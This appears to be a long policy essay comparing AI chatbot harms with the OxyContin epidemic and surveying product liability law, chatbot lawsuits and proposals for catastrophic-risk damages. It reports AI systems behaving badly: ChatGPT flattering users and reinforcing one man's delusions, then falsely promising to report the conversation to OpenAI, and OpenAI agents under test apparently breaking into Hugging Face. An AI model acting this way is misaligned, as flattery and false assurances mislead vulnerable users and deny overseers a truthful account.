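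The study compares how overdose deaths changed after 1996 in the five triplicate states and in the other states. If the yearly death rate rose by 2 per 100,000 people in the triplicate states and by 6 in the others, the estimated effect of greater exposure to OxyContin would be the difference, 4 per 100,000. The comparison removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any national trend. It assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without OxyContin. The economists checked this assumption by looking at the years before 1996.

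They found that the supply of OxyContin was more than 50% lower in the triplicate states in the years after its launch. Those states had higher rates of overdose death at first, but the other states soon overtook them. If the other states had had the same low exposure to OxyContin as the triplicate states, they would have had roughly a third fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017. The gap lasted long after the five triplicate states had abandoned the paper forms.

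Five states are a small group, and something else about them might explain the result. The economists therefore repeated the comparison with other large states and allowed for economic differences, and the result held up. The finding is also more credible because the states had not chosen the forms in response to OxyContin, and California's dated from 1939.

Patients could still get the drug under the forms, which did not delay its launch. The same drug did much less harm where a modest rule changed how doctors prescribed it and how Purdue sold it, which counts against the view that a useful product comes with a fixed amount of harm. The study did not measure how much pain went untreated in the five states, so it does not account for all the harm the rule may have done.

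Forster quotes Altman as saying that his approach to regulation accepts some bad things "as society figures out the resilience". Society took a long time to do that with opioids. Miller notes that American opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, at about 81 prescriptions for every 100 people, sixteen years after the launch of OxyContin.

### Useful products and known harms

AI is useful to far more people than OxyContin was, and in more ways. Most people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe or a piece of code are in no danger of becoming emotionally dependent on it. The comparison therefore fits companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and heavy use of general chatbots better than it fits AI as a whole. It hardly applies to the hacks and scams on Altman's list, because their victims may not use AI at all.

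A confidential 2006 Justice Department report, which *The New York Times* uncovered in 2018, concluded that Purdue had learned of significant abuse of its drug in the first years after the launch. Purdue's executives had testified that they first heard of it in 2000.

OpenAI has published some of what it knows. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

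These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal. More than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan each year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot, which may even help. But OpenAI does know from these figures how many people in danger use its product. If a change to the model harmed only one in a thousand of those 1.2 million, it would harm 1,200 people a week.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told *The New York Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler applied tools that OpenAI had developed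 with the MIT Media Lab to detect behaviour such as excessive agreement, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI could therefore have detected the problem, but this doesn't prove that anyone there had looked.

### Whether dependence raises sales

Chatbots cause nothing like the physical withdrawal that opioids do, and nobody can overdose on one. Researchers study dependence on chatbots with questionnaires, asking people, for example, how upset they would be to lose access.

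The largest early experiment was *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each group combined one of three ways to use ChatGPT (typing, speaking to a neutral voice, or speaking to a more expressive one) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal, or chosen by the participant).

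The type of chatbot and the topic of conversation made small and mixed differences. Time spent was more consistently linked to the results. People who used ChatGPT the most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, so the trial did not randomise time spent. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

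Later accounts have often overstated the result. According to Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now*, the study "confirmed" that heavy users who sought emotional support "developed compulsive reliance", a causal claim that the trial cannot support.

A 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* has a similar limitation. Yutong Zhang of Stanford and her colleagues found that people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to confide in. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) takes this to mean that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction". That may be right, but unhappy people with few friends also have more reason to confide in a chatbot, and a correlation can't show which explanation is correct. Zhang's own comparison was with a snack, or even junk food, which is much milder than one with opioids.

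There is better evidence that flattery brings users back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to flattering or less flattering AI responses about personal conflicts. Those who got the flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the responses more highly and were more willing to use the same model again. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found that users gave better ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgement than to other conversations, though severe cases were rare.

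OpenAI had seen the effect in its own product. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT gush over almost anything users told it, then withdrew it within days, calling it "overly supportive but disingenuous". Lawdragon's *The attorney who's been ahead of Big Tech for decades* (2026) quotes the phrase in its profile of a lawyer suing the company. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in its trials liked the new version. *The New York Times* later reported that those users had also been more likely to come back each day.

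A December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times concludes that safety teams at OpenAI are "structurally outgunned by growth teams". The episode supports that conclusion for one release. But OpenAI reversed its decision quickly once the public noticed the problem, whereas Purdue kept its claim about abuse on the label for more than five years.

Purdue earned more when patients took more pills or larger doses. A ChatGPT subscriber usually pays the same each month regardless of use, and heavy use raises OpenAI's computing costs. OpenAI therefore has less incentive than Purdue had to encourage heavy use, though attached customers are also less likely to cancel. Even if OpenAI never aimed to create dependence, this incentive is growing, because in 2026 it began showing some users advertisements, which bring in more money the longer people stay.

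ITIF's *AI companions risk over-regulation with state legislation* (2025), from a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, points out that critics made similar complaints about television, video games and social media. This is a fair reminder that people often mistake enthusiasm for addiction. But social media is now a less reassuring example because, according to Frances, a jury has found against Meta and YouTube for building addictive products.

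### Concealment and the seller's own evidence

AI companies seem least like Purdue in how much they conceal. Purdue admitted in court that its staff had deliberately misled doctors, and no AI company has made a comparable admission about dependence. OpenAI published its figures on suicidal users without a court order and publicly explained what had gone wrong with the flattering update. In his remark, Altman openly said that harm will happen, while Purdue's salesmen told doctors it was rare.

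The record may change. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety and designed its models to build dependency. No court has yet tested these allegations. But a fair-minded observer of Purdue in 2000 would not have seen the incriminating documents either, because most came out years later through investigations and lawsuits, so the lack of such proof about a young industry is only mild evidence in its favour.

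The likeness is strong on the last point of comparison, reliance on the seller's own evidence. Doctors depended on Purdue for much of what they heard about addiction. The best-known figures on distressed ChatGPT users come from OpenAI, which defined the categories, built the tools used for counting and holds the conversation data. In October 2025, OpenAI also reported results from a test it had chosen, using its own standards. A new version of its model met those standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%.

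The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. For an August 2025 article in Psychiatric Times, researchers had to collect examples of harm from news stories and academic databases because nobody was monitoring it systematically. Such anecdotes can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

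### Cutting people off

The opioid story also gives the AI industry an argument against overreaction. OxyContin is still on the market because some patients need it. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to be cautious about high doses for chronic pain, and many insurers and state officials turned the advice into fixed limits. Some doctors then cut their patients' doses quickly or stopped prescribing. In 2019 the FDA warned that sudden cuts had led to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

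Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) followed 113,618 patients who had been taking stable, high doses. Among those whose doctors reduced the dose, there were about 9 overdoses or withdrawal emergencies a year for every 100 patients, compared with 5 to 6 among the rest. Mental health crises were more than twice as common in the group whose doses were reduced. Doctors may have reduced the doses of patients who were already in trouble, so the cuts may not explain the whole difference.

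A safer product can come too late to reduce deaths. In 2010 Purdue made OxyContin tablets much harder to crush, and many people who had been misusing them switched to heroin. Evans and Lieber, working with Patrick Power, found that the new tablet led to one heroin death for every death it prevented.

A milder version of this problem appeared in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to one of the old models, GPT-4o, and protested its removal. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. According to Platformer, Altman told reporters, "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout." Futurism's *Intimacy Economy* is less charitable about the reversal, observing that "attached users, after all, are engaged users". The two explanations can both be true. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with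 two weeks' notice.

A government that suddenly banned companion chatbots might therefore hurt some of the people it meant to protect, or send them to models with no safeguards. But the same experience weakens Hoffman's case for releasing a product first and improving it afterwards. Safeguards at the start avoid this problem, because by the time a company or regulator discovers that a product creates dependence, many users can't easily give it up, and correcting the problem does harm too.

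### The terms on which medicine accepts harm

An executive could fairly ask why AI should have to be harmless when medicines don't have to be. But the law allows medicines to have side effects only on certain terms, and few of those terms apply to chatbots.

| Condition | Prescription opioids in the United States | Consumer chatbots in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | The company runs trials in people, and the FDA decides whether the benefits justify the risks | The company decides what to test and when to release |
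| Warnings | The FDA approves the label, and since 2001 OxyContin's has carried the agency's strongest kind of warning | Some states require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
| A gatekeeper | A doctor decides who gets the drug and how much | Almost anyone can sign up, apart from age limits |
| Monitoring | The company must report serious unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days | Mostly up to the company, with some state rules on suicide risk |
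| Removal | The FDA can withdraw approval | Usually the company's choice |

States have begun to fill some of the gaps. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the 2025 law SB 243 requires platforms to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. For children, platforms must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, give regular reminders to take a break, and have measures against sexually explicit material. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. New York also requires disclosure and safety procedures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

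A notice that a chatbot is a machine gives users little information. The users in the OpenAI trial already knew this. A drug label lists known risks and how often they occur in trials. Companies could do the same for chatbots only after someone had measured the risks properly. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) quotes a blunter warning from the American Psychological Association, which advises people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy. That advice reaches people who read health advisories, who probably include few of the people who need it.

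Some companies have restricted access themselves. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes how the companion chatbot company Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day and moved to phase out their open-ended chats, after a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old. Before such restrictions, a teenager could start using a companion chatbot without any adult judging whether it was suitable.

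Monitoring is probably the easiest of the conditions to bring over from medicine, because a chatbot company can record every conversation, while a drug company learns of side effects only when somebody reports them. But a record helps little if nobody acts on it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review. Users could not rely on the chatbot to report itself either. According to Adler, when Brooks asked ChatGPT to notify OpenAI of what it had done to him, it falsely promised to pass the conversation on for internal review.

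Requiring trials for every new version of a chatbot would be a much bigger step, and slow drug approval has drawbacks. A painkiller has a few approved uses and stays the same for years, while a chatbot has thousands of uses and its maker may change it every month. The FDA partly avoids this difficulty by regulating health software according to its intended use. A company that markets a chatbot as a treatment for depression may need the agency's permission, but OpenAI does not need it for ChatGPT, even though many people use ChatGPT for similar help.

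OxyContin shows the risk of relying on approval alone. The FDA approved the unsupported claim about abuse along with the drug. In the triplicate states, a condition on how doctors prescribed the drug protected people whom the approval had not. For chatbots, comparable conditions might include an outside check on how a model treats users in distress, or a limit on how long a child can talk to it. Nobody yet knows how well such measures work, and the Virginia report warns lawmakers to weigh the danger of untested rules against the danger of doing nothing. Lawmakers could reduce both dangers by introducing a rule in some places before others and comparing the results, as the economists did with the triplicate states.

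## Product liability and who pays for the harm

Altman's claim that the world should accept some harm from AI leaves open who should pay for that harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wrote in Noema magazine, "Make AI companies pay for the harm they cause." Under such a rule, a company could still sell a risky product if it earned enough from the product to cover the damage.

The blog post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* describes a steam train whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. Suppose the railway earns $50,000 a year from the line and the fires cost the farmer $5,000. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it will keep running trains, because it is still $45,000 better off, and the farmer loses nothing. If a screen over the chimney would stop the fires for $1,000, the railway will buy one. The government doesn't have to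 decide whether trains are worth having or what equipment they need.

Under the same rule, Carl, the retired man who lost his savings to an AI scam, would get his money back. But the rule works only if courts make companies pay, which American courts do only under certain conditions.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Most accident law rests on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. The owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution when *B* is less than *PL*.

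Suppose the AI agent that pays household bills has a 4% chance each year of a fault that sends $100 million to the wrong accounts. *PL* is then $4 million. If asking customers to confirm large payments would prevent the fault at a cost of $2 million, a company that doesn't ask is negligent and must pay for the loss. If confirmation would cost $6 million, the company may leave it out, and the customers bear the loss.

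Negligence law therefore already tolerates some harm and leaves the victims to bear it. Critics who think whoever causes harm should pay for it want a stricter rule.

### Strict liability, from *Escola* to *Greenman*

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California upheld her award because jurors could infer negligence from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the negligence requirement, so that a maker would pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it had been. He argued that an injury can ruin the victim, while the maker can insure against it and spread the expense among its customers as "a cost of doing business".

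Traynor's view became California law nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck his forehead. Traynor wrote for the whole court that a maker is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. Most other states soon adopted similar rules.

The argument for spreading losses applies well to AI. Injuries costing $500 million a year would be a disaster for the victims but would add only $5 a year to the price for each of 100 million subscribers. If AI's benefits exceed its harms by as much as Altman expects, its users should be able to afford the increase.

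But a company that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit may withdraw a product that society would want to keep. The hypothetical product in the discussion of economics brought people $5 billion in benefits a year, while its two worthwhile safeguards and the remaining harm cost $1.45 billion. Under strict liability, the maker would have to pay that full $1.45 billion. If it earned only $1 billion from the product, perhaps because most people used it free, it would withdraw it. Under negligence, the maker would spend $800 million on the safeguards and keep offering the product, but the families of the 50 people who still died each year would get nothing.

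### Defective designs and unavoidable dangers

Strict liability applies only if the product was defective. The exploding bottle clearly was, because other bottles did not explode. A defect is harder to identify when the alleged flaw is in the design, which every copy shares. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide judges, adopted a risk-utility test for design cases that resembles negligence. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. California's rule is more favorable to victims, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

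Most complaints about chatbots concern design, since a chatbot that flatters a deluded user may be working much as its maker intended. Even if the chatbot does more good than harm overall, a plaintiff can win by showing that a safer version would have cost little.

The law also makes an exception for unavoidably unsafe products, and this is the part of product liability closest to the acceptable-harm argument. The maker of such a product is not strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives adequate warnings. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary gave the example of the rabies vaccine then in use, which could cause serious injury, but untreated rabies led to a dreadful death. Courts have applied the exception mainly to medicines. An AI company could argue that every language model makes some mistakes, but it would have trouble calling a particular danger unavoidable if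 an update could remove it.

### The Ford Pinto

In 1970 Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could make it leak and burn. In 1972 Lily Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it. The fire killed Gray and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw.

Five years later, Mark Dowie published an internal Ford memo in *Mother Jones* magazine. The memo compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives and property that would be saved.

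| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

In the popular account, Ford let 180 Pinto owners burn to death to save $11 a car. In 1978 a jury awarded Richard Grimshaw, who had been burned in a Pinto, about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

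Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for federal safety officials, to oppose a proposed rule about fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo did not cover rear-end collisions, and its figure of 12.5 million vehicles was the number sold in the United States in a year by all manufacturers. The value of $200,000 per life came from the government. Grimshaw's jury never saw the memo, because the judge had excluded it. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall safety record was about average for a small car, though its record on fires after rear-end collisions was worse.

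His correction does not clear Ford. The appeal court described evidence that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the fuel tank in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978, after federal investigators counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions. Making the changes to all those cars would have cost about $850,000 per life saved if they had prevented all 27 deaths. That is four times the official value of a life in the 1970s but, even adjusted for inflation, well below today's $14.2 million. Ford's decision might have passed a cost-benefit test in 1970 but would probably fail one now.

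### How mock jurors punish calculation

Schwartz saw a contradiction in the case, because makers are expected to weigh safety against cost under the risk-utility test, but jurors are outraged when they learn that a company has done so. The economist W. Kip Viscusi studied this reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a carmaker that had left a fire hazard uncorrected. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives at risk, and in others it had not.

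The mock jurors tended to award higher punitive damages against companies that had done the analysis. They also punished a company more if it had put a higher value on life, even though a higher value leads a company to install more safeguards. Viscusi thought jurors used the larger number as a starting point for their awards. Companies could conclude that they should avoid such calculations, or at least avoid writing them down.

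The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate with other jurors. In real cases, judges often reduce large awards, as the judge in Grimshaw did. The participants' anger also had some rational basis, because a company that expects a certain number of deaths and goes ahead has made a choice that a merely careless company has not.

AI companies face the same dilemma when they publish what they know. The state lawsuits filed against OpenAI in October 2026 cite the company's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A plaintiff's lawyer could also quote Altman's remark about "bad things happening" as evidence that he expected harm. If courts punish candour, companies will disclose less, so a law that relies on lawsuits may also have to require disclosure.

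### Sacks, Marshall and Baker

People who otherwise disagree about AI policy appeal to liability. When Amodei called for slower development in September, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." In June he had warned that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

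Josh Marshall quotes Sacks's reply in *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, published by Talking Points Memo, the political news site he founded. Marshall dislikes Sacks but agrees that liability is central. He describes the past quarter-century of Big Tech as a history of "improperly accounted for externalities", or costs that companies left to others. Sacks treats liability as a protection that already works, while Marshall thinks technology companies have largely escaped it.

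The Institute for Law and AI gives a better reason than Sacks did for preferring liability to prior approval. A regulator who approves products has to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, when experts disagree about how large the risks are. Courts can wait until harm occurs and make the company pay for it. But Sacks's argument depends on keeping liability law intact, and most of that law is state law. A federal statute that overrode state AI laws and also blocked liability lawsuits would remove the protection he relies on.

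The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, wants companies to be fully liable for any harm and executives to face prison. He imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic signals and causes fatal crashes, or one that falsifies the trial data for a dangerous drug. Baker supports sensible regulation but doesn't trust Trump's appointees to provide it, so he looks to state prosecutors and private lawsuits.

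Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone because the law sets a blood alcohol limit in advance. The law sets no similar standard for testing AI agents, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury after an accident that the company's safeguards had been criminally poor. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a Pinto in 1978, and the jury acquitted the company.

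### Whether AI companies want to pay

AI companies have often tried to limit what they might owe. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that he did not think Section 230, which protects internet companies from some lawsuits, was the right framework for AI. Yet OpenAI's terms of use cap its liability to a customer at $100 or what the customer paid in the past year, whichever is more. The terms do not bind people who have not agreed to them, such as Carl, and courts often refuse to enforce such caps when someone has been injured.

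In 2026 OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for disasters, including those that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. A developer would have qualified if it had published its safety reports and not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Altman says nobody should accept catastrophic harm, but OpenAI was asking for protection from liability for it.

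Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, accepts liability in principle but wants it to focus on harmful uses of AI instead of its development. It warns that founders will build fewer tools if they face "crippling fines or even jail time" for what others do with them. That is a reasonable objection to punishing a company for every crime committed with its model. But the firm's approach would also make swindlers liable for much of the harm, and they seldom pay damages.

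Other proposals would offer companies immunity in return for better behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a system in which companies that accept outside audits and disclose more about their models gain protection from lawsuits. Supporters expect companies to be more open if what they reveal can't be used against them. Whether the public gains depends on how strict the audits are, and victims could lose compensation even if the audits are strict.

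American voters seem to favour broad liability. In a poll for The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% said AI companies should "definitely" or "probably" be legally liable when their products contribute to harm.

### Chatbots in court

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to its chatbots. According to AEI, the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech required the court to dismiss every claim. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

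She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. For example, a parent could sue over the lack of age checks but not simply over an idea the chatbot expressed. Design and expression are hard to separate in practice, because a chatbot's design determines what it writes.

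Character.AI and Google, which the suit also named, agreed to settle this and similar cases in January 2026. The filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that such rulings might give plaintiffs "false hope". He thought lawsuits might instead overwhelm the AI industry.

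In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). A San Francisco judge has since grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with a dozen similar cases. By July 2026 there were about two dozen such cases, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last for years.

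Social media cases have moved faster. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and harmed a young woman who became a compulsive user as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The trial judge rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them, ruling that it did not cover their design choices, and both companies planned to appeal (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). If the judge's ruling survives, AI companies will find it harder to use the same defence.

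An award of $6 million hardly matters to companies worth trillions, but it showed that juries might side with other victims too. In August Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion and to introduce daily time limits for children (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The sum is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement came years after newspapers first reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, and by then many of those teenagers were adults.

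### California against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Its suit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and names Altman personally, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states followed in October. California's suit, filed on 16 November, is unusual because it concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. Product liability fits this case poorly because Hugging Face had not bought OpenAI's agents and OpenAI was still testing them.

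Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole public. His office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments" (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He is also seeking civil penalties. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit to recover its losses.

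OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs had radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's stronger defence is that it investigated the attack, published reports and tightened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

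Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for the case. California courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had applied the idea too broadly.

### New liability laws

Congress could settle some of these questions with the AI LEAD Act, which Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. It would also stop companies from using their terms of service to escape liability. Congress had not passed it when Altman spoke to Politico.

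The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. These rules help people who sue over a model that even its makers do not fully understand.

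The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover money lost to a scam, and companies can't claim under it, so neither Carl nor Hugging Face could use it. A company can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product.

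### Proving that AI caused the harm

In its reply to the Raine family, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents have to show that a defect in ChatGPT was a substantial cause of his death, but they have the full conversations, which is more evidence than most people have when they sue over a drug or a chemical.

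Cause is harder to prove when the evidence is statistical. Suppose 100 patients a year suffer a certain complication, and the number rises to 130 after they start using an AI medical assistant. The assistant caused 30 of the 130 cases, so the chance that it harmed any particular patient is about 23%. Courts generally require a probability above 50%, so if the patients have no other evidence, all 130 will lose and the company will pay nothing for the 30 injuries it caused. If the number had risen to 250, the chance would be 60%, and the company might have to pay for all 250, including 100 that it did not cause.

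Making the company pay 23% of each patient's loss would match its total payment to the harm, but American courts rarely do this. They have occasionally divided payments among companies when a victim could not tell which one had harmed her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares. Ruth and Carl similarly don't know whose AI model imitated their grandchild's voice.

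### Misuse by other people

The swindler who robbed Ruth and Carl should pay them back, but they will probably never find him. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that makers should usually pay for users' mistakes but not for deliberate misuse. A single design change can save millions of users from having to be careful all the time. But a criminal can look for a way around any safeguard, and refraining from the crime takes him no effort.

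OpenAI has used a related defence in a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, a federal judge let a suit proceed over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. A state court is considering a case over her death (Daily Journal (2026)). Judges may find it easier to hold the company responsible when the chatbot spent months reinforcing a user's delusions than when it answered a few questions.

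Courts often excuse a maker when somebody else commits a crime with its product, unless the crime was foreseeable. Altman has made that defence harder for OpenAI by predicting scams and hacks. The company can't plausibly deny that it expected crimes of that kind, though it can deny that it foresaw a particular one. Congress protected gun makers from most such lawsuits in 2005 but has not given AI companies similar protection.

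Sometimes another company can prevent the harm more cheaply than the AI developer. Since October 2024, Britain has made banks refund most people whom swindlers trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000. The banks can delay suspicious payments and close swindlers' accounts. A rule like this would return Carl's $20,000 without anyone having to identify the AI model, though it gives the model's maker no new reason to prevent misuse.

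### Harm larger than a company's assets

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the harm would be $14.2 trillion and the expected harm $1.42 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $50 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, although society would gain more than thirteen times that amount.

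Weil's proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to charge companies for such risks before the catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the danger that nobody could pay for afterwards. In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *A* the company's assets and *q* the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger. The extra damages would be

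*D* = *p*(*H* − *A*) / *q*.

In the example, the expected harm that the company could never pay for is $1.37 billion. If the chance of a revealing accident is 1 in 100, the court would add $137 billion to the damages for that accident. The company could pay this, so the prospect of paying would give it a reason to buy the safeguard. But if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the sum rises to $1.37 trillion, which is more than the company has. The method works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes and arise from the same weaknesses.

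A court would also have to estimate *p*, and experts disagree enormously about it. American law normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so Weil's proposal would require changes to the law. He would also make companies carry liability insurance. This would give insurers a reason to check a model before release, though few could cover a loss of trillions of dollars.

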